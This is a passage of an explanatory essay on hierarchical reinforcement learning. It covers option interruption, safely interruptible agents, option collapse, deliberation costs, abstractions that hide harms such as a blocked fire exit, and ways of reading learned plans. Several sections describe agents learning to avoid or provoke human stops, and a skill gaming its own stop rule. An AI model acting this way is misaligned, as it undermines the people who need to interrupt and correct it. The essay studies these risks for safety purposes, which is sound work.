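Suppose a skill walks to a doorway ten steps away and gets −1 per step, or −10 for the whole walk, but the manager takes over after five steps. If the program treats the takeover as termination, the skill's total is −5, which is better than if it had finished, so it could learn to behave in ways that make the manager take over. If the skill got +1 on arrival instead, it would lose that reward when the manager took over, and it could learn to avoid takeovers. Treating takeover and termination as separate events removes both incentives, because the skill's training then includes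 an estimate of the reward from the remaining five steps.

### The 1999 interruption result

Sutton, Precup and Singh asked what an agent gains by interrupting finished skills, whose policies no longer change. Let Q(s,o) be the expected return, in main reward, from carrying on with option o in state s until it ends. Let V(s) be the expected return from choosing afresh in s. Both assume that the agent completes every later option. At each step the agent compares the two, and it switches if

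Q(s,o) < V(s)

Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent with this rule does at least as well from every state as one that always finishes its options, and better from any state where it has some chance of switching.

Letting the agent interrupt only its current option can't lower its expected return. Runs in which it never switches are unchanged. In every other run, it replaces a continuation worth Q(s,o) with one worth V(s), which is more. The same argument applies to each later option in turn, so letting the agent interrupt any of them can't lower its expected return either.

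In one example, an agent crosses an open plane by way of landmarks, with a skill for walking to each. Completing every skill takes 600 steps. If the agent can interrupt a skill before it finishes, it cuts corners and takes 474 steps, while the best path made of single moves takes 425. In another example, a mass has to come to rest at position 2, but the skill that starts it moving is designed to stop it at position 1. Without interruption, the mass stops there unnecessarily and the trip takes over 200 steps, compared with 121 with interruption. Interruption takes little extra computation, since the planner has already computed the values that the agent compares when deciding whether to switch skills.

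Klissarov and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds only while the skills and their stopping rules stay fixed, and that an agent still learning its skills may switch at every step. The theorem represents interruption as a changed stopping rule, with β set to 1 wherever switching is better. This is harmless for finished skills, but training skills with the changed rule would bring back the problem with the doorway.

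### One grid, four returns

*On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) gives termination and interruption separate functions and compares two modes of acting. The agent finishes each subtask before choosing again in "semi-Markov execution", but chooses again at every step in "Markov execution", while the subtask's reward and end point stay the same.

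One example is a grid with a large obstacle in the middle. The agent starts near the bottom right corner, the goal is in the top left corner, and every step carries a penalty of 1. The manager always sets a subgoal five steps away. The left route around the obstacle takes 12 steps and passes through the bottom left corner, where the agent has a 50% chance of being thrown two squares up. The right route takes 14 steps but passes through the bottom right corner, where the agent has a 50% chance of being thrown all the way to the top.

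A manager trained to finish each subtask before choosing another goes left, and its first subgoal is the square just above the corner. If the agent is thrown two squares up, it overshoots the subgoal, walks back down to it and then goes up again. It needs 12 steps with or without the throw. If the same manager can choose again at every step, the agent keeps going up after a throw and needs 10 steps. It still needs 12 without a throw, so the average is 11.

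A manager trained to choose at every step goes right. If the throw doesn't happen, the agent steps up one square and back down to try again, which takes two steps. The throw fails once on average, so the trip takes 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 steps. This manager does worst of all if it has to finish its subtasks, because after a throw to the top the agent walks halfway back down to its old subgoal.

| How the manager was trained | Return when finishing subtasks | Return when choosing every step |
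|---|---|---|
| To finish subtasks | −12 | −11 |
| To choose every step | −14 | −8 |

The usual arrangement, training and acting with subtasks that run to completion, returns −12, which is 4 below the best result of −8. Acting in the wrong mode accounts for 1 of those 4 points (−12 versus −11), and training for the wrong mode accounts for the other 3 (−11 versus −8).

The walk back down is misalignment on a small scale, because the worker competently pursues a subgoal that the task no longer needs. The walk ends when the agent reaches that subgoal, so the length of the skill limits the damage.

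The best agent is harder for an observer to follow. When it is in the bottom right corner, its manager sets a subgoal five squares up. One step later, the manager switches the subgoal to a square on the far side of the grid, because this makes the worker step back down. The agent never goes to either square. If a manager picks a new subgoal at every step, the current subgoal may be a poor guide to where the agent is going.

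### What the experiments found

Liu and Jing trained agents with four or eight learned options in a grid of four rooms, where random events either moved the agent to a neighbouring square or could drop it anywhere on the grid. In all twelve combinations of settings they tried, letting the trained agent choose again at every step shortened its average trip, and training the manager, which chooses the options, to work this way shortened it further. With eight options and a one-in-three chance of being dropped anywhere, the first change cut the average from 131 steps to 105, and the second cut it to 69. Results varied widely between runs in several of the combinations, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

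They also took HAC, the method that trains its manager as if the worker were perfect, and changed only how the trained agent acted. For a simulated ant that was sometimes moved to a random place on the map, success rose from 49.1% to 72.1%. In three robot tasks without such moves, the gains were only two or three percentage points. Reconsidering helps mainly when events depart from the plan. In one run the ant stalled, which is a failure to achieve anything rather than misalignment. It was moved at step 10 and stalled until step 23, possibly because its worker couldn't act usefully towards the old subgoal from the new place.

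Agents that chose a skill at every step from the start of training did worse. Their managers kept interrupting skills before they finished their subtasks, so each skill's training data included other skills' actions. The method that usually worked best lets skills finish while the agent gathers experience, but trains the manager to choose a skill at every step, which it starts doing after training.

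### When choosing again makes things worse

For agents with two levels, Liu and Jing prove that choosing a subtask again at every step is never worse than finishing each subtask before choosing the next, provided the manager's policy is optimal for the mode it was trained in. With more levels, the proof also requires the top level to have every choice available to the lower levels, and they give a counterexample in which this condition fails.

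Suppose the delivery robot has three levels. The top level learns from the main reward and can choose "go to the lobby" or "return to base". The middle level gets a reward of −1 per step and can reach the lobby either by a path or across a yard of wet concrete. A fence blocks the yard, so the middle level picks the path. While the robot is on the path, builders remove the fence, and the yard becomes the quicker route.

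If the path skill runs to its end, the trip is worth 8 to the top level. If every level chooses again, starting from the top, the top level picks "go to the lobby" again, since returning to base is worth 0. But the middle level now picks the yard, and the trip is worth only 5. The top level would do better to keep the path skill, but it can't choose that skill directly. A person who repeated the order "go to the lobby" at that moment could cause the same switch to the yard.

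### A stop signal on the tram line

The rule Q(s,o) < V(s) compares main rewards, but a person who wants to stop a robot often has a reason that the main reward leaves out, so they need another way to stop it. If the manager acts only when a skill ends, it may not respond to a message for hundreds of steps. Klissarov and colleagues describe agents that check every k steps whether to switch, which would cut the wait to at most k steps but takes more computation. A stop signal that overrides every level avoids this delay, but it takes effect wherever the robot is at the time.

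Suppose the robot has a skill for crossing a tram line in ten steps, and is on the rails from the fourth step to the seventh. At the fifth step, somebody notices that it has the wrong parcel and presses stop. If the robot freezes, it stands in the way of the next tram. If it carries on, it is off the rails three steps later and can wait there. But if the person pressed stop because a child had run out on the far side, carrying on is what they wanted to prevent.

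Suppose there is a 20% chance that a tram comes before anyone can move the robot, a 10% chance that the press was about somebody in its way, and equal harm in either collision. Carrying on is then safer than freezing, but freezing would be safer if 30% of presses were about somebody in the way. The robot can't tell from the press alone which case it is in. Separate buttons for "halt now" and "get clear, then wait" would let the person decide, as long as they know the robot is on the rails.

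Designers should define the stretch where a skill must not be stopped using something the skill can't influence, such as the position of the rails on a map. If the skill itself learned when stopping is unsafe, and it was rewarded for arriving, it would get more reward by labeling every state unsafe, because it could then always finish.

### Safely interruptible agents

A robot that people often stop may also learn to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, people have to shut it down and carry it in. If the robot learns from these shutdowns as if they were part of its job, it has more reason to stay indoors.

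In "Safely Interruptible Agents", pressing the stop button makes the agent follow a separate interruption policy with probability θ, which rises towards 1 over time. The agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still converges to the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

An agent that takes possible interruptions into account may avoid them. For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 can stay put and earn a reward of 0.9 at every step, for a discounted total of 1.8. It could earn 1 at every step, for a total of 2, but only by passing through a state where people may force it to take an action that earns nothing. If they do this at least half the time, the expected total falls to at most 1.75, so the agent stays put, where nobody interrupts it.

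Whether human interruptions affect what an agent learns depends on its learning rule. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best next action, even if a person forced a different one, and Orseau and Armstrong prove that it is safely interruptible. A similar method, Sarsa, uses the next action actually taken, so the forced actions lower its estimates. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if the update instead uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy.

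The proof requires the agent to keep exploring, so the agent must sometimes ignore the button. Under one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, the chance of ignoring a press can be 1/log t at step t, which is still about 7% after a million steps.

The result covers agents that choose single actions, and it doesn't automatically carry over to a manager that applies Q-learning to whole skills. A single action leads to the same reward and next state whoever chose it. But a skill's reward and end state depend on every action taken while it ran, so a run that a person stopped halfway isn't a fair sample of what the skill does. Suppose fetching a box gives a reward of 1 on completion, sorting gives 0.6, and people stop half of the fetching runs. A manager that records each stopped run as 0 will value fetching at 0.5 and choose sorting, so the warehouse problem recurs at the level of skills.

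Throwing away the stopped runs isn't a safe remedy, since Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce a bias of its own. It would be better to record each stopped run as the reward collected so far plus the estimated value of continuing from the point where the person stepped in. Q(β) offers a way to do this, because it can learn the value of a skill under one stopping rule from runs that ended under another. Harutyunyan and colleagues didn't test Q(β) with human stops.

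The result has other limits. Orseau and Armstrong assume the reward is correct and don't consider skills with their own subtask rewards. Their proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa require that the agent can always get from any state to any other, so they don't cover a robot that a tram could wreck. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can be made safely interruptible, and many hierarchical agents, including FuN, use such methods.

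A safely interruptible robot is designed to plan as if nobody will stop it again, so it will start crossing the tram line even if people have stopped it on the rails every day that week. If it took those stops into account, it might wait for a better moment, but it would also have a reason to avoid being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong think a completely different solution may be needed for a related case, in which the agent knows it will be stopped at 2 a.m. and should prepare its tasks for that.

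When people know about a danger, they can write an interruption policy that handles it. If the robot is on the rails, for example, pressing the button makes it drive clear and then wait. But for a learned skill, the people writing the policy may not know which of the skill's states are dangerous to stop in.

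## How the choice of abstraction limits what the planner can see

The planner has no record of those dangerous states either, because an option model covers only a skill's reward and where it stops. How much the model leaves out depends on the choice of abstraction, which includes which skills exist, how long they last, and which features of the state can be used to define subgoals.

A bad choice of abstraction can reduce performance, so that the agent earns less main reward than it could have with other skills, as with the door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door. It can also cause misalignment. If the planner can't distinguish two outcomes that matter differently to the designers, it will choose between them on other grounds, such as speed, and may pick the wrong one every time. This may not reduce the main reward at all.

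Researchers disagree about what makes a good set of skills. *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) lists some of the proposals: skills should lead to bottlenecks or striking events, earn a high reward, differ from one another, speed up later learning, or have a compact description. None of these criteria covers a skill's side effects. Sometimes an algorithm picks the subgoals. *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Rafati and Noelle, 2018) uses unsupervised learning to search a small memory of the agent's recent experience for places worth reaching, such as doorways or the location of a key.

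The number of skills on offer also matters. In *Options of Interest*, Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues (2020) gave an agent in a maze 16 skills and varied how many it could choose from at each decision. With fewer to choose from, the agent learned faster at first but performed worse in the end.

### Learning skills from the main reward alone

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) requires designers to set only the number of options. The agent learns the options' policies, their stopping rules and the high-level policy at the same time, all from the main reward.

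Each option's policy learns much as an ordinary policy does, by making actions more likely if they lead to more main reward. The stopping rule learns by

change in ϑ ∝ −A(s′,o) × gradient of β(s′,o), where A(s′,o) = Q(s′,o) − V(s′)

ϑ represents the stopping rule's adjustable parameters. As in the 1999 interruption rule, Q is the value of continuing with option o and V is the value of choosing afresh. If continuing is worth 5 and choosing afresh is worth 5.2, then A, which is Q − V, is −0.2, and the option becomes more likely to stop in that state.

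Bacon and colleagues tested this in a grid of four rooms and moved the goal after 1,000 episodes. The option-critic agent recovered sooner than two agents that had only single actions. Its options tended to stop near the doorways, although nobody had told it that doorways were useful. With eight options, it also beat DQN, an earlier agent without options, in three of four Atari games. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) applies option-critic's two learning rules to networks that run only some of their parts at a time.

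### Why the options collapse

The main reward does not favour skills that last many steps. An agent can behave optimally in any task by choosing single actions, so one that switches skills at every step can earn as much reward as one that doesn't. Bacon and colleagues found that their agents' skills tended to get shorter during training.

The stopping rule makes this worse. Suppose the high-level policy always picks the option with the highest value. V is then the value of the best option, so A is 0 for that option and negative for every other. The update can therefore only make stopping in a state more likely. Value estimates also fluctuate during training, so the best option will often look second best for a while, and each time its chance of stopping goes up. A little randomness in the choice of option gives the best one a slightly positive A, but estimation errors can easily outweigh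 this.

*Attention Option-Critic* describes the opposite kind of collapse, in which an agent comes to use only one option. An option's policy covers every state in which it can run, so one option can solve the whole task by itself. This probably happens because an option that is slightly better early on runs more often, gets more training and improves faster than the others.

Options can collapse so that each lasts only a single step, or so that the planner has only one to choose. Neither collapse has to reduce the main reward, but both leave the planner with nothing to gain from options. Klissarov and colleagues still list a general solution as an open problem.

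### Charging the agent for switching

Bacon and colleagues' own remedy was to add 0.01 to A, so that an option that was nearly the best would keep running. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, gave this a justification. Choosing an option takes computation, while running one takes very little, so they charge the agent a deliberation cost η each time an option ends. The agent then maximises

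expected discounted sum of [ main reward − η × (1 if the option ends, otherwise 0) ]

and the stopping rule learns from A + η instead of A. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) describes η as the margin by which another option has to be better before it replaces the current one. With η at 0.02, an option worth 5.00 keeps running if a fresh choice is worth 5.01, but not if it is worth 5.05.

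Longer options spread the cost over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, the average cost per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ = 0.99, this average is η for an option that always stops after one step and about 0.11η for one that continues with probability 0.9.

Harb and colleagues tried this on four Atari games. Without the cost, options soon ended at every step. With it, the agent in *Amidar*, where the player runs along the lines of a grid, kept the same option along a stretch of line and mostly switched at intersections. With η at 0.02 and only the immediate cost counted, the score rose in all four games:

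| Game | No deliberation cost | η = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| *Amidar* | 512 | 880 |
| *Asterix* | 1,950 | 5,400 |
| *Breakout* | 395 | 430 |
| *Hero* | 2,625 | 20,100 |

Other settings did much worse. When the agent also counted the cost of future switches, it scored 0 in *Hero* with η at 0.005 and 700 in *Asterix* with η at 0.01. Each setting has one reported score, so chance may explain some of these differences. The effect of η also depends on the size of the game's rewards, so designers have to tune it for each task.

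The repair adds a preference for changing course less often, which the main reward doesn't contain. Suppose a delivery robot's current skill leads through a puddle, which the main reward penalizes by 0.015, and another skill goes around it but is otherwise just as good. If the switching penalty η is 0.02, the robot drives through the puddle because the penalty for switching is larger. The designers may accept this, but η also applies when switching would avoid something they care about more than puddles. If the main reward penalizes that thing by less than 0.02, the robot won't switch to avoid it either.

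Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, show that the agent can't find the right cost for leaving an option by maximising its return. The cost is only ever subtracted, so the return is highest when the cost is zero. Instead, they train the cost towards the value of the current option minus the value of the best alternative, or towards zero if the alternative is at least as good. If the values are accurate, the agent is penalised for leaving an option that is still the best, but not for switching to a better one.

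They compared several costs in a four-room grid, over ten training runs each:

| Cost of ending an option | Steps per trip | Steps per option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 1.5 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 30.2 | 2.3 |
| Higher for short-lived options | 68.7 | 27.3 |
| Based on the gap in value | 19.1 | 3.0 |

The duration-based cost produced the long options that the designers had asked for, but trips took more than twice as long as with no cost, so an option's length is poor evidence of its quality. The value-based cost gave the shortest trips, with options that lasted only three steps on average. In a pinball maze whose goal had just moved, the agent with the value-based cost succeeded in 52% of its first ten attempts, compared with 18% for a fixed cost and 15% for the duration-based cost, though results varied widely between runs. The value-based method depends on accurate values for the main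 reward.

### How much reward a learned subgoal can lose

In a manager-worker agent with learned subgoals, the encoder determines which features a subgoal can specify. *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up to HIRO, bounds how much main reward the agent can lose because of this restriction.

Nachum and colleagues compare the best manager that sets a subgoal every c steps with an ideal one that could call up any c-step behaviour directly. The loss is the gap between their values in the worst state:

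loss = largest value over s of [ V_ideal(s) − V_subgoals(s) ]

Now take any behaviour the ideal manager might want, and find a subgoal that makes the worker imitate it. For each of the c steps, compare the states the behaviour leads to with the states the imitation leads to, using the measure from the frozen-subgoal test, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If a weighted average of these distances is at most ε for every starting state and every behaviour, then

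loss ≤ 2γ R_max ε / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γ^c) ]

where R_max is the size of the largest reward or penalty in any state. With γ at 0.99 and c at 10, the last of the ten steps has about 91% of the weight in the average, because everything that follows depends on where the behaviour ends.

The bound is loose. With the same numbers and R_max at 1, the loss is at most about 2,071ε. Values lie between −100 and 100, so the loss can never exceed 200, and the bound is useful only if ε is below about 0.097. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 requires an ε below 0.0005.

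The proof also assumes that the reward depends only on the state, that the manager makes the best use of its subgoals, and that ε covers the worst case. An agent can't check every state and behaviour, so Nachum and colleagues trained their encoder on an average over stored experience. The bound therefore supports their training method but doesn't guarantee the performance of any agent they trained. Still, outside the simplest mazes, their method was the only one they tested that came close to matching subgoals given as plain map coordinates.

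Even a loss of zero covers only the main reward. If ε is 0, the manager can produce every behaviour, including the careful ones, but it still chooses among them by main reward. Other guarantees place weaker requirements on the abstraction. *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats each subgoal as a region of states and proves that planning over regions is nearly optimal if the regions are bottlenecks and each option has similar rewards and similar chances of reaching other places wherever in the region it starts. Dietterich, in *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, identifies conditions under which a subtask can "safely" ignore parts of the state. "Safely" there means that learning still converges to the right policy for the reward, so the agent may ignore a state variable that never affects the reward.

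### Two skills that reach the same dock

Suppose a warehouse robot has to bring a trolley to the loading dock, but a stack of crates is in the way. The robot has two skills. "Push through" takes four steps and shoves the crates against a fire exit, while "go round" takes five steps and leaves them alone. The robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching the dock and none on the way, and γ is 0.9.

If the state includes whether the exit is clear, the two skills stop in different states. The model of "push through" gives 0.9⁴ = 0.656 for "at the dock, exit blocked", and the model of "go round" gives 0.9⁵ = 0.590 for "at the dock, exit clear". If the main reward ignores the exit, both states are worth 10 and the planner pushes through, by 6.56 to 5.90. But the prediction includes the blocked exit, so people can find it and act on it. If they add a penalty that makes the blocked state worth 8, "push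 through" is worth only 5.25 and the planner goes round.

If the state leaves out the exit, both skills end in the same state, "at the dock". The planner still chooses to push through, but its prediction no longer shows the harm. Adding the fine doesn't change the choice, because an inspector imposes it after the robot arrives. The robot therefore learns a value below 10 for the dock, and that value applies to both skills. After many deliveries by pushing through, the dock is worth 8, which makes pushing through worth 5.25 and going round 4.72. As long as the dock's value is positive, the planner prefers pushing through because it is quicker.

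| Does the main reward count the exit? | Is the exit in the state? | Push through | Go round | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 6.56 | 5.90 | Push through |
| No | No | 6.56 | 5.90 | Push through |
| Yes | Yes | 5.25 | 5.90 | Go round |
| Yes | No | 5.25 | 4.72 | Push through |

In the last row, the main reward is right, but the robot still blocks the exit on every delivery. The abstraction causes this misalignment and also lowers performance, since the robot actually earns 5.25 when it could earn 5.90. When the main reward leaves out the exit, the robot does the same harm, but there is no loss of performance that would reveal it.

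The robot would have learned to go round if the fine had arrived while the skill was still running, because the fine would then have been included in the reward part of that skill's option model. A manager without an option model that learned each skill's value from the total reward of whole deliveries would also have learned to go round, since only one of the skills leads to fines.

Putting the exit in the state doesn't help if the harm is over before the skill stops. Suppose a third skill drags the crates in front of the exit at its second step and pulls them away after its third. It stops with the exit clear and receives no penalty, so its model is the same as that of a harmless skill of equal length. Designers could add a third part to the option model, the expected discounted number of steps with the exit blocked, which here is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The agent could learn this in the same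 way as the reward part, by counting 1 for each blocked step. However, the designers would first have to recognize that a skill might block the fire exit.

### Would a learned abstraction keep the fire exit?

There is a general argument that agents will tend to lose such features:

1. An abstraction ignores some differences between states.
2. Designers or training methods select it for the main reward it allows the agent to earn, or for how compactly it describes the agent's experience.
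3. Some differences that people care about don't affect the main reward and do little to help describe the experience.
4. Keeping a difference takes up capacity, so selection favours abstractions that drop these ones.
5. A planner can't avoid a harmful outcome that its model doesn't distinguish from a harmless one.
6. Therefore, if the harmful way is quicker or cheaper, the planner will take it.

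The warehouse example shows the fifth premise. The fourth is the least certain, because a large network may have capacity to spare, and a feature that nobody rewards can still be useful for prediction. The warehouse robot can't drive through the crates without moving them, so its encoder would probably keep their position. The encoder would be more likely to lose the fact that the door behind them is a fire exit.

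In one task studied by Nachum and colleagues, a simulated ant had to push a small block through a corridor, and the reward depended mainly on the block's position. They altered either the ant's or the block's coordinates in a successful agent's observations and measured how far the learned vector moved. The vector was much more sensitive to the block's position, though the ant's position still had an effect, especially early in the episode. The encoder's training objective didn't include the reward, so any influence of the reward must have come through the experience the agent gathered while pursuing it.

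Keeping more of the state partly answers the argument, since the table shows that a fine works only if the exit is in the state. But when Nachum and colleagues used the whole observation as the subgoal, it did much worse than map coordinates outside the simplest mazes. Dietterich likewise found that his method was practical in most cases only if it ignored parts of the state. Designers therefore have to choose which extra features to keep.

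Designers can choose abstractions for safety instead of reward. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) builds an abstraction in which every unsafe state the agent has explored belongs to an unsafe abstract state, which may also include some safe states. In a warehouse, for example, this would keep "exit blocked" apart from "exit clear" even if both had the same reward. The method needs labels for unsafe states, and the rule covers only states the agent has already visited. *SMARLA* (2023), which predicts safety violations from abstract states, found that the best level of detail depended on the environment, the agent and the reward, so a level that works for one warehouse may not work for another.

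A planner that uses only single actions will also block the exit if the exit isn't in its state. But it predicts every state along the way, so if the exit is in the state, a rule against blocking it can rule out the third skill's detour at the second step. The planner that uses skills can't apply the rule there because it has no prediction for that step.

A more hopeful objection is that skills don't have to come from a reward, since Klissarov and colleagues describe methods that learn them from demonstrations. Warehouse workers mostly keep fire exits clear without being rewarded for it, and a robot that imitates them would do the same. If every skill on the list is careful, the planner can't choose a careless one, even if it has no information about exits. Limiting the planner to these skills protects people. Adding single actions would weaken that protection, although it protected the agent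 from bad skills in the two-room grid.

This seems to be the best reply to the argument, but it depends on how the skills are extracted and used. A planner can use a careful skill where no worker would, for example by calling "park the trolley" in front of the exit. Demonstrations also include bad habits. Suppose workers push the crates against the exit in 3% of the recordings. A robot that learns one skill from all the recordings will block the exit about 3% of the time. But a method that sorts the recordings into distinct skills may turn those 3% into a separate skill. If it does, the planner will choose that skill for every delivery because it takes one less step.

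## What can be read from the inside of a learned skill

The designers could delete the skill that blocks the fire exit if they could tell it apart from the others. Telling skills apart is hard because a learned skill usually consists of a network's weights and a number or vector that selects the skill. A skill is opaque if people can't tell its effects or purpose from this internal representation.

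### Three kinds of opacity

At first, the skill has no readable label, only the number 17, which is its place in a list. Its effects are unknown because nobody has checked where it leaves the crates. Nobody knows why the planner keeps choosing it, either.

Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the others. An engineer who watches skill 17 a few times sees a trolley arrive at the loading dock and names the skill "bring trolley to dock". The name is readable and true, but it omits the skill's effect on the exit. A second engineer runs the skill 100 times with a camera on the exit and finds it blocked after every run. The engineers now know about the blocked exit, but not why the planner chooses the skill. It may choose skill 17 to save a step, or because a blocked exit keeps people from walking through the dock and delaying the robot.

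The difference matters once the engineers delete the skill. If the planner used it only to save a step, it will switch to the next quickest skill, which may well be harmless. If the planner gains from keeping people out, it will favour any other skill that keeps them out, such as one that parks the trolley across the door.

Sometimes the reason a planner chose a skill is easier to find than what the skill does. In the earlier warehouse example, an engineer could see from the two skills' values, 6.56 and 5.90, why the planner pushed through, but would not learn from them that the skill moves crates.

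### Subgoals that decode into pictures

Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that some hierarchical agents behave in ways people can't interpret. In *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) built an agent called Director whose subgoals people can look at.

Director has a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen next. It compresses what the agent has seen into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Every eight steps, the manager makes eight choices with eight alternatives each, which allows about 16.8 million different subgoals. A decoder expands these choices into a target vector g, also of 1,024 numbers. The worker's reward depends on how well the current state vector s matches it:

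r = (g · s) / m²

where m is the length of the longer of the two vectors. The reward reaches 1 only if they match in both direction and length. The world model can also turn a state vector back into an image. Because subgoals are vectors of the same kind, it can draw them too.

Hafner and colleagues tested Director on a simulated ant that had a first-person camera and was rewarded only for touching an object in a maze. Director learned to reach the object reliably in all four mazes, while a similar agent without a hierarchy succeeded only in the smallest. The pictures of Director's subgoals made sense. In one maze, they showed a purple wall in the middle, then the reward object, then the brown wall behind it. In Crafter, a survival game, they showed more wood in the inventory and, as night fell, a small cave to hide in. Director's subgoals can be drawn directly, whereas FeUdal Networks had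 to search for later states that matched each goal.

The worker's reward depends on the 1,024 numbers, though, not on the picture that another network produces from them. Two subgoals can look the same if they differ in something the image doesn't show. In an example from Hafner and colleagues, the subgoals for a walking robot show a forward-leaning pose, but the vectors probably also specify high speed, which a still image can't show.

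Suppose a subgoal is a vector of two numbers. The first represents being in a doorway, which is visible, and the second represents speed, which isn't. The subgoals (3, 0) and (3, 4) then give the same picture of a robot in a doorway. Under (3, 0), a robot that stands there earns a reward of 1, and one that runs through at speed 4 earns 9/25, or 0.36. Under (3, 4), the rewards are swapped. A person who approved the picture could therefore get either behaviour.

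A picture can also show irrelevant details, because each subgoal specifies the whole state. A picture of the doorway includes the crates beside it, whether or not they matter to the manager's choice. Hafner and colleagues suggest that future agents could mask the irrelevant parts. The picture also doesn't explain why the manager chose that subgoal. The manager receives a bonus for novel states as well as the main reward, so it may have picked a cave for shelter or because the agent had seldom seen one.

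Hafner and colleagues expect the pictures to be useful mainly for investigating failures afterwards, and sometimes for intervening while the agent runs. The ant takes 50 steps a second, so it gets about six new subgoals a second, or 375 in a one-minute episode. A person could review a recording of them but couldn't approve each one in advance.

### Plans that nobody designed

Director's designers gave it a manager and a fixed place for its subgoals. Some networks form plans without either, so researchers first have to find where the plan is. Much of this research uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable.

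The networks in these studies follow a 2019 design by Arthur Guez and colleagues and learn by trial and error, with no options and no separate model of the game. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) nevertheless found an internal plan that predicted a network's actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that the network paced in cycles at the start of a level, which gave it extra time to compute. Someone who saw only the pacing might have mistaken it for confusion.

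Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, first chose two concepts that a planner might need for each square of the board. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. The value of each concept is either one of the four directions or "never".

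They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a concept from a network's internal activity. Each main probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer held for one square, so it could work out little of the answer by itself. These probes did far better than probes given the board instead. Together, their predictions formed routes that grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The predictions also became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move.

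A probe may pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested whether changing the plan changed the behaviour. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the network's activity at the squares of the short route, and the vector for the direction of the long route at its start. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar size.

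| Layer changed | Agent's route | Same, random vectors | Box's route | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random vectors varied widely, but the trained vectors did better in every case. This is strong evidence that the network acts on the plan the probes detect. Finding the plan depended on the researchers guessing the right concepts, because a probe for the direction of boxes can't reveal a plan about something else. Guessing is easier in Sokoban than elsewhere because there is little to plan except moves and pushes.

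Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read a network's plan without probes. They inspected all 96 of its channels, each of which holds one number for every square, and found that 59 represented the plan. For example, one of these channels might have high values on the squares from which a box would later move down. Erasing the memory of these 59 channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

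Changing the channels also steered the agent better than using the probes did. Changes to the box channels produced the intended action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the probes. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan. They couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels, so even this small network isn't fully readable.

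Taufeeque and colleagues' most useful finding for oversight is how the network chooses between routes. It extends its candidate routes a few squares at a time and tends to follow the first one that connects a box to a target, which is usually the shortest. The channels that hold the plan don't represent a route's length, so the network isn't giving short routes a higher value, even though the game deducts 0.1 for every step. The researchers used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

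The earlier studies had already made the plan readable and shown that it affects behaviour, but they hadn't found this reason. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but anyone who read the plan and assumed it followed the reward would have predicted the wrong route.

### Finding skills inside a sequence model

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025) looked for skills in sequence models, the kind of network behind language models, which predicts what comes next in a sequence. They trained theirs on recordings of agents to predict the next action and the next observation, with the two predictions weighted separately in training. The recordings included no rewards and no labels for the agents' goals.

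The recorded agents had to visit coloured squares in a set order, and a wrong colour ended the attempt. In one version, the agent moved around a 7 by 7 grid with eight colours. In the other, it controlled the joints of a simulated ant on a field with four colours. The grid's colours came in fixed pairs, so there were four possible subgoals, and each recorded task combined three of them. A model could predict an agent's moves better by inferring which pair the agent was heading for.

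The models partly learned to do this. In the grid, linear probes identified the current subgoal about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% from the middle layers onwards. Guessing among four equally common subgoals would give 25%. An agent's first few steps often fit several destinations, so 100% probably isn't possible. The probes gave more weight to the right subgoal as the trip went on.

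Kobayashi and colleagues then tested whether they could set the subgoal themselves. The layers of these models pass along a vector of numbers, e, that each layer adds to. A controller is a matrix U that changes this vector between two layers:

e ← e + U e

The researchers trained one controller for each subgoal, using the true subgoals as labels and leaving the sequence model unchanged. When they switched the controllers on in the right order, the model completed longer tasks than any in its training, with the subgoals in new orders. The controllers worked best near the middle of the model, although probes could still read the subgoal close to the output, so finding where a subgoal can be read doesn't always show where it can best be changed.

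### The metacontroller

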